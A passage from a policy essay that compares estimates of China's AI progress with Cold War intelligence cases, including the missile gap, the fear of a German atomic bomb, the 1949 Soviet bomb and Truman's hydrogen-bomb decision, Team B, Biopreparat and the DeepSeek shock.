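These interests favor different estimates, as the Air Force's and the Navy's did in 1960. American companies want officials to fear China and customers to believe that American models are far better. Chinese companies want customers to believe that the gap is small. An estimate is worth checking if its source gains from it, but it can still be the most accurate one, as the Navy's forecasts were.

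Analysts of AI can also mistake capacity for achievement. Qian complains that people in Washington cite China's electricity supply and number of engineers as signs that it is about to catch up. This is almost exactly the error of 1960. A power station can't show that a company has trained a better model, just as a factory couldn't show that the Soviets had filled their launchers.

The most careful count of capacity, however, now makes China look weaker than it is, because it counts chips and leaves out what Chinese companies gain from copying American models. During the missile gap, counting factories made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. Someone who knows only that history might lower every estimate of Chinese strength, including the one based on chips, which is already too low.

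The dispute about intentions is a closer parallel. In 1960, US intelligence agencies could not agree whether Moscow wanted superiority, and today nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure whether Beijing wants to build superhuman AI. The Soviet Union developed the SS-6 missile and kept testing it but chose not to build many. China could similarly support its AI companies without putting its chips into one giant project. Signs that it is moving towards such a project would be more useful to an American planner than another benchmark score.

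The Foreign Policy article argues that Washington may be measuring the wrong thing. Washington focuses on how good each country's best model is, while Beijing judges its progress by how widely people use AI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear what the percentages count. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* applies a similar argument to the military, giving the advantage to the armed forces that adopt AI fastest. In 1960, analysts improved their estimates by counting missiles on launchers instead of all missiles. If both articles are right, the equivalent now would be to count the AI systems that companies and armed forces use. But adoption would matter less than the best model if AI could speed up its own development, which is the main worry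 of people who want to pace frontier development.

### What does not carry over

Corona satellites could settle the missile gap because an ICBM site is too big to hide and nobody could use a missile without one. A trained AI model is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Satellites can photograph the data centre that produced it, but the photographs don't show whether the model is weak or strong. They therefore cannot disprove a government's fear of a secret Chinese model, and that fear could last much longer than the four years of the missile gap.

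The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that a false claim could lead other countries to spend heavily on copying something that does not exist. Such a claim would resemble Khrushchev's bluff about mass-producing missiles. A country's reputation in AI could then matter as much as its real ability.

American agencies can, however, test the models that Chinese companies release, which makes a bluff about those models hard to sustain. In 1960, American analysts had no SS-6 to test, so they had to infer its qualities from radio signals, photographs and the judgment of American engineers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can put its own questions to a Chinese model, as it did with DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek somewhat overstated its model's abilities but admitted that the model trailed the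 leading American ones, so the exaggeration was far smaller than Khrushchev's.

A released model shows the least that China can do, because its developer may have a better one that it has not released. Factory capacity showed something closer to the most the Soviets could do. Officials should therefore expect that estimates from tests will tend to understate China's strength, whereas the estimates of 1960 overstated Soviet strength. The missile gap is a good argument against assuming a hidden Chinese lead that the tests don't show, but it gives much less support to treating the tests as a full measure of China's ability.

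Washington also believes that it is ahead in AI, whereas in 1960 many there believed that they were behind or about to be. In February 2024, however, AI specialists working with the Pentagon told a government symposium that China had caught up and even pulled ahead in some areas, and they warned against overestimating the American advantage, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Critics of the missile gap had worried that Americans were underestimating their advantage. Tests since then have not supported the specialists' claim for the most capable models, though they may have meant particular military uses.

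The closer precedent for today's choice is therefore McNamara's decision in 1961. He knew that the United States was ahead and had no evidence that the Soviets meant to overtake it, but he built for the worst plausible case because they had the means to do so. Officials who say that "every month counts" despite a lead of six to nine months are reasoning in much the same way. McNamara's 1967 speech suggests that, before accepting this argument, they might want to know how strongly a rival would respond to their own acceleration. He had underestimated how far his build-up would push the Soviets to build, and better measurement of the existing gap would not have helped him much.

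McNamara's precaution of building more missiles was also less dangerous than racing to build more capable AI would be. The extra missiles wasted money and probably encouraged Moscow to build more, but they did not create the control problems that a more capable AI system might. If AI companies race against a threat that doesn't exist, they may take risks that would harm both countries. On this point, the comparison understates the case against racing.

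The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists acknowledges that a sprint based on a mistaken belief can still be a sensible decision, and gives the example of the American race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which never built one. It borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not match a state's real situation. It recommends gathering more intelligence about the rival and treating alarming claims with caution, which is compatible with thinking that China is a serious competitor.

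Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, disputes the very idea of an "AI arms race". In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a CNAS podcast conversation, he focuses instead on how the armed forces can absorb AI, how the Defense Department's culture has to change, and how to keep the public's trust. His view carries some weight because he comes from the service that made the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles in 1960, and because his former job gave him every reason to stress the threat. But he is talking mainly about how the military uses AI, and someone who agreed with him on that could still fear losing the lead in frontier models.

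The strongest reason to reject the comparison is that progress in AI may compound. AI systems that do research help to build their successors. A Soviet missile did not help to build the next one, so both sides could still respond if a force arrived two years early or late. Suppose a certain level of AI capability doubles the speed of a country's research, and the leader reaches it six months before the rival. In those six months, the leader makes a year's progress at the old speed. When the rival reaches the same level, it is still six months behind, but the difference in capability is twice as large as before.

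In 1960, an error of two years led American leaders to spend and fear too much, but the country remained safe. If progress in a technology compounds, a much smaller error could leave the United States behind a rival that was pulling away. Someone who expects AI to progress this way can accept everything the critics say about the missile gap and still want a wide margin before slowing down. The size of that margin depends on whether research by AI systems speeds up as the systems improve and, if it does, how far a shortage of chips would hold China back. The declassified estimates cannot be used to answer either question.

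## What overestimating the rival costs

Mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to build more missiles than it needed. Overestimating a rival's AI could do harm beyond wasted money. A government might lose only some safety research, or it might start a race when no other country was racing.

### The separate costs

The most direct loss is time for safety work. In the earlier invented example comparing pauses, officials who believe the lead is two months when it is really eight would choose the six-week pause and accept a 17 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 8 per cent. If they discovered the mistake within a few months, they could recover part of this loss because most of the lead would remain, though their companies would already have built more capable systems.

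Officials who respond to the alarm by speeding up also add risk. In the same example, racing carries a 20 per cent risk, and a real acceleration would probably raise it by giving evaluators less time with each system. The formula for expected loss understates the resulting harm because it counts only harm to the leading country.

A sprint can also turn an imaginary competitor into a real one, if it persuades Chinese officials that they must also build the most capable systems. If an American agency then correctly reported a Chinese crash programme, American officials might take the report as proof that the first estimate had been right too.

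Spending and special powers can outlast the fear that justified them. Once a government has signed contracts, given an agency new authority or freed companies from safety rules, the people who benefit have reason to defend the arrangement.

Missed cooperation is the hardest cost to notice, because a government that makes no offer can't learn whether its rival would have accepted. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host describes policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley that began by assuming China would never slow down, or even that it did not care about safety. Staff of frontier AI companies took part. Talk of a race also weakens people in China who want restraint. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which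 opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Why the Allies feared a German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. In December 1938, two chemists in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and physicists soon saw that this might make a bomb possible. In July 1939, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, Hungarian-born physicists working in the United States, consulted Albert Einstein. That autumn, Alexander Sachs took a letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt, who appointed a committee on uranium, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history.

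Szilard, Einstein and several other early advocates were Jewish émigrés from Europe, and they had good reason for their fear. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. It also controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors, and quickly repaired the plant after an Allied attack, according to HistoryNet.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, when scientists became convinced that they could build a bomb soon and reasoned that the Germans could too. In June, Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, warned that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew whatever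 the Americans knew. The warning also helped his aim of speeding up the American project.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew. The historian Mark Walker finds that the two programmes had achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. But in the winter of 1941–42, the German army reviewed its uranium research and concluded that Germany could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, according to Walker's book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. The army handed the project to a civilian research council. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists thought in June 1942 that a bomb would take three to four years, and Hitler decided against a sprint. German research continued on a small scale and had not produced a working reactor by the end of the war.

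German scientists used the American threat much as Compton used the German one. After the army withdrew, they risked losing their funding and their exemption from military service. Werner Heisenberg argued that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and he won Speer's support.

Heisenberg and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker later claimed that they had visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in September 1941 to persuade physicists on both sides not to build atomic bombs. Walker thinks their conduct at the time does not fit this story. In his view, Heisenberg hoped to learn how far the Americans had got, because he feared that they would drop atomic bombs on Germany.

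### How long the correction took

The British had worked out by the end of 1943 that the German atomic programme was going nowhere, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates this to as early as that summer. British intelligence could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he refused to treat the matter as settled until someone had explained away the early interest of German scientists and the reports that Germany had enough uranium. American analysts later had much the same difficulty ruling out Soviet missile sites.

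Other officials were changing their minds. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June, he was describing the race in the past tense.

The decisive evidence came from the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944, they reached the university at Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading physicists. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from the papers there and other evidence that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to build one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the mission had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945, three years after the German army's decision.

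In *Spying on the Nazi and Soviet Bombs*, a review of Vince Houghton's history of atomic intelligence, McDonnell (2020) stresses that the Americans became sure about the Nazi bomb program only by occupying Germany and questioning its scientists. An American government worried about a secret Chinese AI model could not do the same.

### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed for some months because, as Underwood (2009) quotes him in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. He asked to leave late in 1944, when he learned that they had abandoned their project.

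According to Wellerstein, Rotblat was the only scientist who did. Some of his colleagues wanted to see whether the theory worked, while others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers, and most were content to let others decide. Security officers accused Rotblat of spying. He showed that their evidence was worthless, but they still forbade him to discuss his reasons, so his colleagues could not weigh his argument.

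Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that the fear of a German bomb was already easing in 1943, while many of the project's scientists began to worry about a post-war arms race. By the time the Alsos mission had shown that the fear of a German bomb was unfounded, officials now wanted the bomb for use against Japan and as insurance against the Soviet Union.

The Bulletin puts the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, money and labour that could have gone to other war production. It argues that the rush to build the bomb also helped the Soviet Union build its own sooner, because Soviet spies could steal the American work. Fear of Germany also led to attacks on the Norwegian heavy-water operation. Commandos raided it three times and 140 American bombers attacked it between October 1942 and February 1944, after the German army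 had given up on a wartime bomb.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Einstein and Szilard each later called his part in the project the greatest mistake of his life, though Einstein's part was mainly the letter to Roosevelt. Wellerstein gives a reason to read Szilard's later opposition differently. Szilard had supported building a bomb to deter Germany, and he turned against the project as its aim became using one on Japan, which had no such weapon.

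The fear was reasonable on the evidence of 1939 to 1942. Germany had the knowledge and a similar programme, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified a large effort. The Bulletin accepts this, even though it calls the sprint mistaken. The decisions of 1944 are harder to defend as a response to Germany, because officials kept the fear available as a justification while the evidence for it dwindled.

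Groves could reasonably demand near-certainty about Germany because each extra month of work did little harm compared with a German victory. The same caution could do far more harm if a government kept racing to build more capable AI until it had equal proof about China, because each new generation of systems would add to the danger at home.

### Wrong about the level, the speed or the aims

Compton judged Germany's level of knowledge correctly but misjudged what its government would do next. Estimates of China can be wrong on either point, and different evidence corrects each error.

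A rival's level is how capable its systems are now, which tests partly show, and its speed is how fast those systems improve. Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and is considering a six-month pause. If China keeps its normal pace, the United States will still be a month ahead when the pause ends. Officials who know the exact lead but wrongly expect China to advance one and a half times as fast will think China would be two months ahead by then, and they will reject the pause.

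People can also mistake steady progress for catching up. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. According to Hindustan Times, Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Although Musk's forecast sounds alarming, it would leave China at least six months behind, about where it has been for years.

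Test scores cannot show the aims of a rival's government. Transformer notes that China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and that the latest Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing has not gathered the country's chips into one project either. However, *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that Beijing is tightening control over where companies build data centres. Osaji sees this as part of a plan to make AI cheap enough to export widely, but such control might also help Beijing concentrate computing power if its aims changed.

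A mistake about Beijing's aims can discourage cooperation, though it does not change the size of the lead. Officials who believe Beijing is committed to winning whatever the consequences have little reason to propose a joint slowdown.

### Why China always seems to be catching up

In December 2026, Zilan Qian reviewed the beliefs that let people in Washington describe China as "catching up" regardless of test results. She calls them the "but China" bundle. Some are about AI's inputs, such as talent, electricity and data, and others are about how companies sell AI and how widely people use it.

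In the debate over talent, people point to prominent researchers who have returned to China and to DeepSeek's success with staff trained at home. Qian answers that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. This is good evidence against a mass return, but the 100 researchers had already chosen America by 2019, so the figure doesn't measure how many younger researchers now stay in China. DeepSeek's small staff could also mean that a Chinese team can do a lot with few people.

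China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that China generates less per person and that its industry uses almost two thirds of the total, but neither point is much evidence of how quickly China could supply new data centres. Her stronger argument is that power is of little use without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. This holds only while the shortage lasts. If Chinese factories learned to make many more chips, cheap power would help China run them even if the chips were inefficient.

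The belief that China has an advantage in data rests on its large population and its government's access to information about them. But Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and platforms such as WeChat are closed to other companies. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of text. Qian concludes that developers in both countries draw this text from much the same, mostly Western, internet. Pre-training also matters less now that leading American companies use more than half of their compute on later stages. Her argument is weaker for Tencent, which has access to WeChat because it owns the platform.

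ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that American companies keep only a narrow lead at the frontier, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and that Chinese firms are arguably ahead in industrial use and in adoption across poorer countries. Qian does not think such strengths are critical to frontier progress. They could still be a reason to value the frontier lead more highly, as the main American advantage, but they do not shorten it.

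Qian thinks the deeper cause is anxiety. She says people confuse China's ambitions with its achievements and treat a few striking examples as typical, and that many are still in shock from DeepSeek's January 2025 model. Within days of its release, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Qian may be right about many of these people, but their questions about what China has not released can still be fair.

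### Who gained from the race story

In 2017, the year China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Other executives cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if Congress restricted technologies such as facial recognition. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the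 lead on AI". The following year, the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than 100 million dollars for candidates who favoured the industry's agenda.

Military contractors made a similar case. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI and the software company Palantir both won large contracts. The warnings may not have caused the larger request or the contracts, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

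Companies use the story of an AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked for looser copyright rules on training data. The story's popularity among companies is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses, because its main funder has close links with Anthropic and paid for research groups that influenced the chip controls.

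Defenders of the race story reply that the competition is real, and they have a case. Chinese developers are only months behind, and several of their chief executives say they want to build AGI. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) reports that one panellist at a Johns Hopkins conference in April 2026 argued that the two countries were rivals because both believed they were. Sacks answered that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests". Both can be right, and the panellist's argument also describes how an exaggerated fear of a race can cause one.

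Some of the officials who most want to win do not overestimate China. In remarks that Hass played in *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a June 2026 Brookings podcast episode, Bessent called China second and "trailing substantially". A more accurate estimate might change the mind of someone who thinks China is about to overtake the US, but Bessent would learn little from it.

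## What underestimating the rival costs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly almost four years before its analysts expected. Within five months, President Harry Truman had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a decision that is the closest historical match to the choice between pausing and accelerating AI.

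### Why the forecast was wrong

The CIA had been making much the same forecast for three years. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the agency's analysts began in October 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953 for the first Soviet bomb, and moved towards the later date after further study. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA's director told Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible".

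General Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought they would never manage it, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks. But most American atomic scientists had estimated at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years, as the physicist Herbert York recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or had never heard it.

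The CIA's analysts had little direct evidence, so they based their estimate on how long the American programme had taken. In June 1947, they judged that the Soviets had at most a small reactor like the one the United States had started in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in 31 months, so the analysts called January 1950 the earliest conceivable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one only about four months before that. The analysts had expected it much later than January 1950 because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium.

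The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade uranium ore and restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Soviet ore often contained only 1 to 2 per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more in the best Western ore. The analysts did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts did have a clue. A chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making exceptionally pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. By January 1947, the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that the Soviets must be building two large plutonium reactors. But they had estimated that the Soviets had too little ore to supply such reactors, and they trusted that estimate over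 the calcium evidence.

Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, also helped. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there. As late as July 1950, the CIA believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, says that espionage saved them a year or two. By that estimate, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying, still two or three years before the date the CIA thought most likely. Spying therefore explains between a quarter and a half of the CIA's error.

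The Soviet government tried to keep its successful nuclear test secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own nuclear programme. It did not know that American planes were carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. On 3 September one of them picked up debris from the test, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. Three days before that, CIA analysts working apart from the scientists studying the debris had issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

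### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion in forms of hydrogen. In 1949, nobody knew how to build one, but physicists expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. In October, Lewis Strauss called for an intensive effort to build it. He was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. Others who called for it included the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon.

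The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed the effort, but in the same report they recommended developing atomic weapons for use on the battlefield and studying how to expand production of uranium and plutonium.

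Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that its only purpose would be to destroy vast areas and the civilians in them, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance, so the pledge would not need inspectors.

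The advisers in the majority wrote that it was by no means certain that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. This proved too optimistic, since the Soviets tested one six years later. The advisers' other arguments did not depend on Soviet speed. They said that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.

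The Atomic Energy Commission's five members split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb at that time. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), all five told Truman that the Soviets could probably develop one in about the same time as the United States, so the opponents were not assuming a slow rival. Henry Smyth, one of the opponents, said a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The minority, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and build the bomb if the talks failed. Dean warned that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

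### Truman's decision

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked Oppenheimer and his fellow adviser James Conant why they thought the Soviets might follow an American example of restraint. He found their reasons unconvincing, and Bundy agrees that they never gave good ones.

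On 31 January 1950, Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, brought their recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. In his statement that day (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950), he said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

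Truman asked whether the rival could build the weapon. Someone weighing a pause would also need to know how soon the rival could build it, whether the United States would notice, and whether the United States could still catch up if it waited. None of his advisers seems to have analyzed these questions for him.

The surprise of the Soviet bomb in 1949 also led Truman to order a review of American strategy. The resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr reports that having the bomb also made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950.

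### What waiting would have cost

York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He started from the actual tests. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Explosive force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb explosion | 10 megatons |
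| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large atomic bomb | 500 kilotons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4, a bomb that got part of its force from fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a hydrogen bomb readily adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

The Soviets tested a true equivalent three years after the American Mike test. People who thought the Soviets had nearly won the race counted the nine months from Mike to the Soviet Joe 4 test. But Joe 4 was probably smaller than the American King test, and its design could not be scaled up to the size of Mike.

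York assumed the United States would have held back and the Soviets would have carried on regardless. The Americans would still have improved their atomic bombs, as the advisers recommended, and had a bomb of King's size by late 1952. In August 1953, they would have detected Joe 4 and started a crash programme. At the pace of the real programme, they would have tested their own hydrogen bomb in April 1956. York thought better computers and three more years of research might have brought the test forward to as early as September 1955.

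In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested theirs in November 1955, two months after the earliest date for the American test or five months before the latest. York considered the gap unimportant, because a country needs years after a successful test to build many weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. It also had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons in 1955, while the Soviets had about 200.

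York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have been slower too. Mike had shown them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them information about how it worked. He thought that without Mike they would have had their first true hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. If he was right, the Soviet program was an early case of drafting.

### Objections to York's reconstruction

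Strauss believed that waiting for a Soviet test would have left the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy. Bundy calls this almost surely nonsense and finds York "persuasive technically, but not politically". Bundy argues that any president who renounced the bomb would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to have a breakthrough. A president who expected this might reasonably refuse to wait even if he accepted every date in York's account.

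York's result also depends on the warning from Joe 4. If the Soviets had gone straight to a true hydrogen bomb, the United States might have learned of it only in November 1955. York allows 25 to 32 months for a crash programme, so the American test would have come between December 1957 and July 1958, leaving the Soviets ahead for more than two years. The American stock of atomic bombs would have reduced the danger, but this scenario is still worse than York's worst case.

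The American discovery also involved luck, so a later programme might not have made the same discovery on schedule. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations showed that Teller's original design would not work. The successful idea came in early 1951, after what Bethe called "a series of accidents". One was the choice of mechanism for a test that year, which other physicists could easily have designed differently. Soviet scientists would have needed good luck too, which makes both the dangerous and the reassuring cases less certain.

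How much the Soviets learned from the fallout is also disputed. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Mike's debris could have revealed the main secret, that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. He thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet hydrogen bomb were about as long as the Soviets would have needed to use that information. The Soviets later said they had bungled their analysis of the debris. If so, they learned from Mike only that a large hydrogen bomb was possible, and forgoing the test might have delayed them less than York expected.

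Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between the two options he was given but should have had a third. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a hydrogen bomb, as Fermi and Rabi's pledge implied. Research could have continued on paper, and planes with filters could have watched for violations. Nobody developed the idea for Truman, and Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted it. The proposal had to come before the first test, because afterwards at least one country would know how to build the weapon.

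Both the test ban and York's patient strategy rely on a signal as clear as a large nuclear explosion, which spreads evidence across the world. A rival's AI programme might not produce such a clear signal.

### Soviet missiles and Team B

In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had underestimated for much of the 1960s how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The missile gap had been a false alarm, and by 1965 Defence Secretary Robert McNamara was saying that the Soviets had stopped trying to match the American force. But the Soviets passed the American total of 1,054 land-based long-range missiles around the end of the decade and had about 1,500 by 1972.

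Wohlstetter compared 51 Pentagon forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviets later deployed. Even the high end of the forecast range exceeded the real number only nine times. This is strong evidence that the forecasts were consistently too low. It does not show that the United States had fallen behind overall, because the country was by then putting several warheads on each missile and had more warheads than the Soviet Union.

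His article strengthened critics who thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet aims. In 1976, the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts compete with its own analysts using the same secret evidence. The best-known group, usually called Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

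Team B tried to correct underestimates of the Soviets and ended up overestimating them. It expected them to have perhaps 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half as many. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. By that reasoning, failing to find a weapon could never be reassuring. In 1989, the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had substantially overstated how fast the Soviets were modernising their forces.

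### A programme that grew under a ban

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspection system. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

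In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. American intelligence suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

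This is the clearest of these cases in which one country stopped and its rival secretly sped up. Former participants say this was partly because Soviet officials did not believe the United States had really stopped. A rival could also disbelieve a government that pauses AI development, particularly if that government's companies keep their data centres running.

The Soviet deception does not show that Nixon was wrong to stop. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and more American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. By underestimating the programme, the West mainly lost time to prepare vaccines, treatments and disease monitoring. A secret AI programme could be harder to counter if AI capability alone decided who dominated, because a leader that paused would have no equivalent of the nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

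### The DeepSeek shock

In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1. In mathematics and programming, it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had released as a preview the previous September and in full in December. The gap was about four months, counting from the preview.

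People who had thought China was years behind learned that they were wrong. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, yet DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, got similar results and published much of its method. It also let anyone download its model, so the model's abilities were immediately available worldwide.

Other conclusions went too far. Many reports said that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. That figure was the company's estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was based on, and it left out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. R1 also did not put China level with the United States. OpenAI had announced its next model, o3, in December with much better results, so the American lead, counting unreleased models, was longer than the four months between public releases.

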